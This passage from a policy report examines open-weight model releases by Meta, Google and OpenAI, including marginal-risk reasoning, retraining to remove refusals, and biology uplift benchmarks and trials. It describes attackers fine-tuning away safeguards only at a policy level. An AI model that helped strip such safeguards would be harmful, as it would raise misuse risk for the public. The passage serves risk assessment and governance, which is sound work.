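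Five days later Zuckerberg announced a return to open weights. Meta released the small model Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg published an essay the same day. Chan and Ortutay (2026) commented on its timing, just after the hacking disclosure, in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

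Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejected the idea that AI's dangers justify leaving control of it to very few people, and argued that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has historically gone badly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quoted his view that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed".

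This develops Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that well-resourced institutions would use open models to keep bad actors in check. In 2026 he worried more about the institutions themselves becoming too powerful. That is a serious concern, and open weights address it in a way that a free chatbot cannot. Even if billions of people use Meta's assistant, Meta can change it, watch how they use it or withdraw it, whereas someone with a copy of the weights doesn't depend on Meta.

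But the essay also uses "distribution" in a weaker sense. Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for people who want more computing power. Meta could provide both with closed models. The value of spreading power widely also doesn't show that a particular set of weights is safe to publish. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, giving it to everyone would also give that group more power.

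Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them, Axios reported. This could partly answer the complaint that Meta's own executives decide whether its models pass. Meta did not mention any such review when it announced Muse Spark Open.

### Muse Spark Open and the models that stayed closed

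Meta did not commit to opening every new model. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also noted that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models. Meta would therefore gain little from the exemption by opening its most capable models, so European law probably does not explain its return to openness.

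Meta then launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wants to keep closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. The security reason fits Meta's earlier warnings about safety. The performance reason may have more to do with offering the product on Meta's own servers.

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the essay. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed that Muse Spark Open was the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. So when Meta released it, the company already had a newer Muse Spark and the more advanced Muse Wonder. Google follows a similar pattern with Gemma and Gemini, though Muse Spark Open is far larger than any Gemma model, with 816 billion parameters. It can take in a million tokens at once.

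Meta released the weights through Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and several other companies offered to run the model for customers. Meta also ran the model entirely on Apple desktop computers and had it edit an iPhone app and video footage.

Muse Glimmer's Apache licence has none of the commercial conditions in the Muse Model License, so Meta presumably wanted to keep some control over how other businesses profit from the larger model. Copies of the larger model are already spreading beyond Meta's own pages. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, puts it in another format for running on local machines, under the same licence.

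### What made the later model safe to open?

Muse Spark 1.2 was clearly more capable than the first version. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports the scores below on a general index of AI ability.

| Version | Index score, August 2026 | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Hacking risk | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (April) | 43 | High | Moderate or lower | Closed |
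| 1.1 (July) | 51 | High not ruled out | High not ruled out before safeguards | Closed |
| 1.2 (August) | 54 | Not stated in the October announcement | Not stated in the October announcement | Opened in October as Muse Spark Open |

Version 1.2 could in principle be less dangerous than version 1.0 even if it is more capable overall. That would be surprising unless Meta had deliberately made it less dangerous, because the scientific skills that contribute to chemical and biological risk usually improve from one version to the next.

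In its October announcement, Meta wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta could have reached that conclusion in at least four ways, and some are better reasons to publish the weights than others.

| Possible explanation | Would it justify open weights? | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta removed dangerous knowledge from the open version | Yes, if an attacker could not cheaply restore it | Low scores even after training in biology and hacking |
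| Better tests showed that the earlier ratings were too cautious | Yes | Experiments in which people got little help from a retrained model |
| Similar open models had become available | Partly, because the release would add less risk | Comparisons with those models after the same retraining |
| Meta counted new safety training as a safeguard | No, because an attacker can remove it | A high rating before the safety training and a moderate one after it |

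The second explanation is quite plausible. Meta had given the original model a high rating because it could not rule out serious help, and more informative tests might have done so. The third also has some support, because the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same index in August, above Muse Spark 1.2. But Meta's framework measures a model against what people could do without general-purpose AI, so similar models being available should not by itself have lowered the rating.

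The announcement offers most support for the fourth. Meta wrote that open weights carry their own considerations, that it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training "for that reason", and that the results showed strong safeguards. For an open release, the most important question is whether the model was safe without this training, and Meta did not say that it was. A careful company might still add the training for ordinary users even if the model were already safe.

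Retraining is a realistic possibility. PyTorch announced support for further training of Muse Spark Open, including reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used to make gpt-oss more dangerous in its test. Researchers and businesses have good uses for these tools. Meta could fairly point out that the cost of retraining such a large model would stop most individuals, but not a well-funded group.

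If Meta followed its own rule for open-weight models, it trained a version of Muse Spark Open in each risky domain and measured what that version could do. The announcement contains no results from any such adversarial fine-tuning. Meta directed readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available "soon". That report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

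The most useful figure Meta could publish there is the retrained model's chemical and biological risk rating with its refusals removed. If that rating was moderate or lower, Meta could have been right both to keep the first Muse Spark closed and to publish this one's weights. If it was high and fell only after the extra safety training, Meta published a model that anyone with enough skill and computing power could return to high risk.

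## Does it matter that similar models are already public?

When Meta published Muse Spark Open, anyone could already download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had scored slightly higher on a general index of AI ability. Since attackers could already use Kimi K3, Meta's release may have added little danger. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all relied on some version of this argument. It can justify a particular release, but if developers apply it to one release after another, the total risk can grow a great deal.

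### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it does not:

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

Suppose that without the release there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that the release raises the chance to 1.1%. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 110, so the marginal risk is ten expected deaths a year and the absolute risk is 110. A marginal risk near zero means only that the release changes little, and the absolute risk could still be very high.

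An early source for this approach is a policy brief called *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method with six steps:

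1. Specify who might misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, hacking and biological weapons. It found that most of this research had not clearly assessed marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond that of existing technology.

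*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison in European transport regulation, where a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays roughly level. The total risk from open-weight models can grow with each release, because people keep the models they have already downloaded.

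### How the three developers used the argument

Google made the simplest version of the argument. It expected the first Gemma to add negligible risk because people could already use larger and more capable systems, but it did not test how dangerous those systems were. Even for Gemma 2, it published hacking and self-proliferation results for Gemma and Gemini, but not for the larger open models it had in mind. Readers had to assume that a model with better general abilities was also at least as good at dangerous tasks, which was plausible in 2024.

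Google later extended the reasoning to security. Its September 2025 safety framework allows it to protect a model's weights less strictly if similar public models have weaker security, according to a passage quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

Meta's 2025 framework covered only disasters that were "net new", meaning that people could not already cause them with existing tools and resources. In April 2026, Meta changed the baseline for comparison from existing tools and resources to a world without general-purpose AI.

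Of the three companies, OpenAI did the most to measure how much risk its model added to that of models already public. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this marginal risk more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were public. They compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models on biology tests. Without retraining or a browser, gpt-oss was not a large advance, since at least one of the three scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

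The version that OpenAI had retrained for biology did better. The table uses the same transcribed chart scores as before, in percent.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss | Best existing open model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | +1.1 |
| Long-form questions | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3 Thinking) | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | +4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | +7.3 |

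Wallace and colleagues considered the long-form difference within noise, but the lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant. So gpt-oss added most on the two tests of fixing laboratory procedures, which were also the only tests where it was still clearly worse than experts. Looking only at the average would therefore understate the importance of the gain there.

The comparison was uneven, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could make those models perform better than their scores show, so the marginal risk was probably smaller than the table implies. But test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run or retrain. gpt-oss-120b needs only one data-centre chip, which could make it more useful to a small group than an equally capable model that needs several.

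OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. This represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A closed model is a weaker baseline than an open one because OpenAI can ban the attacker or fix the flaw they exploited.

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with any open models, and relied mainly on gpt-oss being bad at the harder tasks. The claim that similar models were already public therefore supported the release only in biology, where OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of risk.

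### Muse Glimmer

The clearest example of this argument is Meta's assessment of Muse Glimmer, in which Meta compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of three open models, two of similar size and one larger. The scores below, in percent, come from Unsloth's copy of Meta's model card, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the same figures.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
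|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

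Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests, by about eight points on average. It trailed Gemma 4 31B on four of them and beat Qwen3.6-27B on five. Meta concluded that the model was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release".

That conclusion is well supported for an attacker who can run Kimi K3, at least if retraining would improve both models by similar amounts. It is less certain for someone with only a home computer. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer to run on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which reduced its average performance by about 1%. An attacker limited to such hardware would have to choose among small models, and Muse Glimmer beat the better of its two small rivals by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA. That increase is modest, but ProtocolQA tests a skill that OpenAI treated as an important bottleneck.

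The comparison also can't show that Kimi K3 or Gemma 4 is safe. Google has published no dangerous capability results for Gemma 4, and it justified earlier Gemma models partly by pointing to larger open ones. If each developer points to someone else's model, nobody may have measured how dangerous any of them are. Meta relied only partly on such comparisons. It also ran its own tests of the obstacles that real attackers face, but it did not include the scores in the card.

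Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's risk ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger but closed model, rather than arguing that the release added little risk beyond models already public. It could not have made the same inference for chemistry and biology, because it had rated Muse Spark's risk there as high before safeguards. On ProtocolQA, Muse Glimmer scored only seven points below Muse Spark.

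Meta could also have argued that Muse Glimmer added little to the hacking risk from models that were already public. Qwen3.6-27B, one of those models, scored 60.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, while Muse Glimmer scored 51.7. They scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.2 and 76.0. These tests measure ordinary software work, so they are only loose evidence about cyberattacks, but they suggest that Muse Glimmer did not give attackers a much better coding model than they already had.

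### How small steps add up

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding with the open models available today. Five developers then publish models in turn, and each model raises the chance by 20% compared with the one before. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any series of small increases:

$$p_n = 1\% \times 1.2^n$$

| Releases so far | Chance of success | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
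|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | | |
| 1 | 1.20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.44% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.73% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.07% | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 2.49% | 20% | 149% |

If 100 groups try, the expected number of successes rises from one to about two and a half. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than what people already had. If all five follow a rule that allows increases of up to 25% over the latest public model, all five will publish.

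Developers may not notice such small steps. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so an improvement from 25% to 30% means two or three more correct answers. Wallace and colleagues noted that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points wide.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a similar warning and concludes that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that limit stable. Wallace and colleagues shared this concern and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

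One solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A pre-AI baseline doesn't change when someone publishes a new model. In the example, a developer that allowed at most a 50% increase over the original 1% would stop at the third release. The paper also found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

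An absolute threshold works similarly. If developers agreed never to publish a model that gave attackers more than a 2% chance, they would stop at the fourth release, however small the latest step was. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries, such as the US standard that the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

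Nobody can currently calculate such a figure for AI-enabled biological attacks, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data. AI developers therefore use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's High level. These are less precise, but they don't loosen automatically when a competitor publishes something dangerous.

A standard that compares open releases with the best closed models loosens as the closed models improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends lighter checks for open releases that are well below the best closed models. Now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for hacking, an open model could be far weaker than Astra and still be much more dangerous than anything available when OpenAI published gpt-oss. The framework partly deals with this by setting red lines that no release may cross and by asking developers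 to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

### What defenders of open releases can reply

A developer can argue that withholding a model achieves little if others will publish similar ones anyway. If a rival is going to release an equally capable model in four months, withholding this one delays attackers by at most four months.

But a second model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. Williams and colleagues argue that attackers might not know about the first model, might find it harder to use than the second, or might get further by combining the two. They were discussing companies that weaken their safeguards to match a competitor's, but the same points apply to publishing weights. Muse Glimmer, for example, may be easier to use than a larger model because it is small.

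The reply is also weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. An attacker who already has one good model may gain little from another, but if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the combined chance is about 2%. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* uses the analogy of a badly secured laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other careless laboratories would not make this one acceptable, because each adds its own chance of a leak. The analogy fits loss of control fairly well, but misuse less well.

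The availability of similar models also raises a problem of responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each company could say that its own precautions would not have saved him, but some courts would hold all five liable. Developers are in a similar position when they all excuse their releases by pointing to the others.

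Another reply is that defenders also gain from open models. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their thresholds for this reason, so a model that is acceptable in a well-prepared society could be too dangerous in a poorly prepared one. In the example, if better defences cut the attacker's chance by 20% after each release, the chance would fall slightly, to about 0.8% after five releases. If defences did not improve, it would reach 2.5%. The second case probably fits biology better than hacking, because biological defences take longer to build.

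But developers should count these benefits the same way they count the risks. If similar models are already public, defenders have them too. A company that says its model barely helps attackers because they have alternatives can't fairly say it greatly helps defenders, unless it explains why the same alternatives wouldn't serve defenders as well. It might have a good explanation, for example that its model is much better at ordinary programming but no better at biology.

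The best objection to a fixed baseline is that it could block harmless releases. If 45% of novices can already complete a dangerous laboratory task with an existing open model, releasing a new one with which 40% can do so would add almost no risk. Yet the new model would look alarming against a 2023 baseline of 20%. As more capable models become public, a strict rule based on a pre-AI baseline would block more and more such releases.

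A developer can reduce this problem by reporting both the marginal comparison, which shows what a particular release would change, and the fixed one, which shows how much danger has built up. If the marginal change is small and the accumulated danger is large, blocking one more model may do little good, but governments and companies have a strong reason to invest in defences. The accumulated danger is also a reason not to publish the next, slightly better model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommended considering other ways to provide the benefits of openness, and predicted that some future models should not be open at all.

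### When OpenAI may relax its safeguards

OpenAI has written a version of the marginal argument into its rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, has a section called "Marginal risk", which the first version lacked. It applies if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

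- rigorously confirms that the other release has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI did not need this provision for gpt-oss because it had rated the model below High. The provision would matter if a rival published an open-weight model that reached High in biology and OpenAI wanted to publish one too.

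The last condition would then be very hard to meet. OpenAI could train its model to refuse more requests than the rival's, but attackers could remove the refusals from both, so OpenAI's safeguards would be more protective only when users left them in place. The condition would be much easier to meet if OpenAI kept its model closed. The framework's marginal-risk section does not discuss this case, so OpenAI would have to decide whether removable safeguards count.

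Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge the abilities and safeguards of a competitor's model, partly because companies keep some of that information secret. This matters less when the competitor's model is open, since OpenAI can download it, retrain it and test it directly. Estimating the effect on overall risk would still be difficult. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful company, so it limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one.

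OpenAI said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so these conditions may change.

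## Would the same model pass all three developers' tests?

The same model would not necessarily pass all three developers' tests. A model that becomes dangerous only after retraining would pass the kind of tests Google has published for Gemma but fail the kind OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Meta's 2025 and 2026 rules also differ, most clearly in how they treat a dangerous model that has an equally capable open rival.

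### The rules side by side

The Google and OpenAI columns combine each company's framework with what Google did for Gemma and OpenAI did for gpt-oss. "Not disclosed" means the information isn't in the company's framework or safety reports.

| | Google | OpenAI | Meta, 2025 rules | Meta, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The model as shipped (Gemma 4 without safety filters) | The model as shipped, without refusals, and retrained for biology and hacking | No explicit rule on retraining | For open weights, a version trained in the risky domain |
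| Attacker assumed | Not disclosed | Skilled, with specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget | Low- or high-skilled, depending on the scenario; budget not disclosed | Able to retrain the model; budget not disclosed |
| Baseline | Gemini and, up to Gemma 3, larger public models | o3, human experts and, in biology, three open models | Existing tools and resources | What people could do without general-purpose AI |
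| Threshold | Critical Capability Levels, but Google must fully assess only frontier models | High; the biology scores that count as High are not disclosed | Significant help towards a catastrophe | Substantial contribution to a catastrophe |
| Who decides | An internal governance body | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
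| Who checks from outside | Not disclosed for Gemma | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method | Not disclosed for Llama 4 | Outside experts "where appropriate" |
| What is published | Scores for Gemma 2, a conclusion without scores for Gemma 3, no dangerous capability results for Gemma 4 | Scores before and after retraining | Conclusions without scores for Llama 4 | Biology and chemistry scores for Muse Glimmer; for Muse Spark Open, a conclusion in the announcement and details in the model card |

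Each company makes the final decision about its own model. OpenAI's reviewers saw the most, but none of them could have stopped the release.

The OpenAI column describes a single release in August 2025, and the company might handle the next one differently. It has been rewriting its framework. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached a threshold.

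### Three imaginary models

Suppose all three companies measured how much a model helps with biological weapons on the same 100-point scale and set their thresholds at 50. No such scale exists, and their real thresholds differ, but this assumption makes the rules easier to compare.

- **Model A** scores 30 as shipped and 60 after retraining that a well-funded criminal group could afford.
- **Model B** scores 60 as shipped, and anyone can already download another company's model that also scores 60.
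- **Model C** has not yet been tested. It is weaker than its maker's closed model, which scores 80.

| Rules | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Publish, judging by past practice | Could publish | Could publish without a full assessment |
| OpenAI | Do not publish | Probably do not publish | Depends on its score after retraining |
| Meta, 2025 | Not settled | Probably publish | Probably exempt |
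| Meta, 2026 | Do not publish, if the rules cover it | Probably do not publish | Depends on its score after retraining, if the rules cover it |

### Model A: dangerous only after retraining

Google would see a score of 30 and have no reason to hold the model back. Its framework doesn't rule out retraining a model before testing it, but Google has never published such a test for Gemma.

OpenAI designed malicious fine-tuning to catch models like Model A. OpenAI would find the score of 60, rate the model High and be unable to rely on safeguards that an attacker can remove. It could still miss a version that needed $50 million of training to reach 60, because its hypothetical attacker could not afford that. It also would not have noticed if retraining made a model dangerous at AI self-improvement, because it retrained gpt-oss only in biology and hacking.

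Under its 2026 rules, Meta would also retrain the model and rate it high risk. It could then publish the weights only if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Refusals would not really do that, although Meta doesn't explicitly exclude them as a safeguard. But Meta has to follow these rules only for models it classes as frontier, and a model that looks weak as shipped can easily fall outside that definition, as Muse Glimmer did. Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, and might do the same for Model A.

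Under Meta's 2025 rules, the decision would have depended on which version of the model Meta tested. If it had tested only the shipped version, it would have rated the model moderate risk and released it. If it had retrained the model before testing, it would have found significant help towards a catastrophe and kept the model in-house.

A rule that blocks every version of Model A could be too strict. Someone with enough money and data could make almost any model dangerous, so it matters how much Model A's weights would help. Publishing them would add little if the same group could retrain an older public model to 58 for the same price, but a lot if the older model only reached 35. To measure the difference, a developer has to retrain the public models too, which OpenAI did not do when it compared gpt-oss with its Chinese rivals.

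### Model B: dangerous, with an equal already public

Google's original argument for Gemma, that people already had access to more capable systems, would almost justify releasing Model B. Google's current framework is stricter and, if Model B counted as a frontier model, would require Google to make a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Google could take into account that a similar model with few safeguards was already public, so its governance body could reasonably approve or reject the release.

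OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Releasing Model B would add little to what open models can do, since its rival is equally capable, but Model B is already at High. The marginal-risk provision in OpenAI's framework would probably not help, because OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

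Meta's two sets of rules differ most in this case. If the rival open model counts as an existing tool under the 2025 rules, the disaster is no longer "net new" and Meta can release the model. Meta did not say whether other companies' AI models count, but the natural reading is that they do.

The baseline that Meta adopted in 2026 excludes the rival model from the comparison. Model B would be a material factor in a weapons scenario, so Meta would rate it high risk and need safeguards that still work once an attacker has the weights.

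But the 2026 text doesn't fully settle the question, because Meta doesn't say which comparison takes priority. If the control group in an uplift study used the rival model, as Meta's definition allows, Model B would show no uplift, and Meta might conclude that it contributes nothing.

The 2025 rules also gave companies a reason to wait. Suppose Meta and a competitor each had an unreleased model that scored 60. Meta could not release its model first, but it could do so once the competitor had, even though the model was just as dangerous as before. Under the 2026 baseline, the competitor's release would not change the verdict.

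### Model C: weaker than a dangerous closed model

Model C is probably the most realistic of the three. OpenAI has given its closed model Astra a Critical rating for hacking, and Google has withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out that its closed model Muse Wonder posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. If these companies keep their best models closed, most of their future open models will be in Model C's position.

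The closed model's score of 80 doesn't show whether Model C is above or below 50. Google's own rules would let it publish Model C without finding out, although a careful team would probably run the framework's optional preliminary check.

OpenAI would test a retrained Model C directly. gpt-oss was in a similar position in biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High, so the useful comparison was with the older o3. This kind of comparison becomes less useful as closed models improve, because the newest model below the threshold may be old and much weaker than the open model. OpenAI would then need to rely more on fixed capability criteria, and it has not published those for biology.

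Under Meta's 2025 glossary, a frontier model had to exceed the most advanced models available. Model C is weaker than its maker's own closed model, so it would probably have been exempt. The 2026 definition is broader and includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

Muse Spark Open is a real example. Meta released it three days after the Muse Wonder models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called the company's most capable. Muse Spark Open was weaker than those models but generally more capable than the first Muse Spark, which Meta had rated high for chemical and biological risk. It was therefore a frontier model on a natural reading of the 2026 definition, and Meta evaluated it under the framework. Whether it should have passed depends mainly on how dangerous it was after retraining, which Meta did not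 say in the announcement.

Even the broader definition can miss a model that is over the threshold. Suppose the weakest model Meta had ever rated high scored 60. A new open model at 55 would be over the threshold of 50, but Meta could class it as non-frontier because it was weaker than every model already rated high. The 2026 rules would still cover it if Meta had trained it with at least $10^{26}$ operations, but many open-weight models are trained with fewer.

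### How far practice has converged since gpt-oss

Meta's written rules now call for retraining much like OpenAI's before an open release. Google has made no comparable commitment for Gemma.

The published results have converged much less:

| Developer | Written commitment to retrain before an open release | Published results of adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No | None for Gemma |
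| OpenAI | Yes, as a general standard | Yes, for gpt-oss |
| Meta | Yes, since April 2026, for frontier models | None in the Muse Glimmer card or the Muse Spark Open announcement |

The most detailed public evidence from any of the three developers is still OpenAI's, from August 2025. OpenAI has not released another general-purpose open-weight model since then, so it has had little reason to repeat the test on a stronger model.

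Meta could change this fairly easily. It promised in its 2026 framework that its preparedness reports would describe how it elicited a model's capabilities, how much time and money it spent, and what access it gave inside and outside evaluators. If the full report on Muse Spark Open includes all this, readers will know roughly what kind of attacker Meta had in mind and how hard its team tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

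The companies have converged more on which models to publish. All three now release open models that are weaker than their best closed ones, which Meta did not do in the Llama years. Testing the open model directly therefore matters more, because the closed model is less and less likely to be below the threshold.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses "systemic risk", as Constantin explained. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, whatever its licence. According to Kitson, the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Kitson also noted that Meta had refused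 to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Google and OpenAI signed it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release such a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

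Neither law explicitly requires a developer to retrain a model as an attacker would, or sets a capability score above which the developer may not publish the weights. But SB 53 could give Meta's retraining rule some legal force, since a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined. This partly answers the Center for AI Policy's complaint that nothing in the United States made Meta keep its promises, though the risk of fines could also lead companies to promise less.

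The limits on computing power could also miss some important models. gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At a typical working rate of about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for an H100 chip, that comes to

$$2.1 \times 10^{6} \times 3600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, or about a third of the EU's limit and 3% of California's. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but a version of Model A the size of gpt-oss would not trigger either limit automatically.

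Muse Spark Open is much larger. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per active parameter for each token, so with 42 billion active parameters the model would reach the EU's limit after about 40 trillion tokens. That is within the range of recent training runs, so the model may well be above the limit. Reaching California's limit would take about 400 trillion tokens, or a lot of additional reinforcement learning.

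### Independent ratings

No independent body appears to have rated these three developers' open-weight practices against each other. General indexes, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade companies as a whole, so readers can learn little from a grade about how a company decides whether to publish weights.

Some narrower ratings exist. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluates the public summary of training data that Meta published for its closed model. The summary scored 72% for transparency and 48% for usefulness in the part of the evaluation about the document itself. The evaluation is a helpful check on one of Meta's disclosures, but it doesn't cover dangerous capabilities or compare Meta with Google and OpenAI. METR's review of gpt-oss is much more relevant to open weights, but it covered only OpenAI.

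## Have later events borne out the developers' judgments?

Later research mostly supports what the developers concluded about models released up to August 2025. But few outsiders have tried to make those models as dangerous as a determined attacker might, and there is little evidence about the larger releases of 2026. A developer's case for publishing weights can rest on three predictions:

- The model is not dangerous as shipped.
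- Nobody can make it dangerous by retraining it.
- The release adds little to what people could already do.

OpenAI made all three judgments about gpt-oss. Google and Meta published much less about retraining, so most of the evidence on modified Gemma and Llama models comes from outside the two companies.

### The models as shipped

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its open-weight model Beam with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer. All 13 showed extensive knowledge of biology. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, including how to troubleshoot experiments, they scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. This somewhat weakens OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, which depended on the model being worse than experts at troubleshooting. But the models only had to pick the correct statements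 from a list. OpenAI's tests required saying how to fix a failed procedure, which is probably harder.

Reflection also sent the models 398 high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and gpt-oss 61.3%, while no other model except Beam refused more than 35.9%. Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss are more cautious than most open models, although gpt-oss still answered nearly four in ten requests. These figures apply only if users haven't removed the models' refusals.

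### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

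| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
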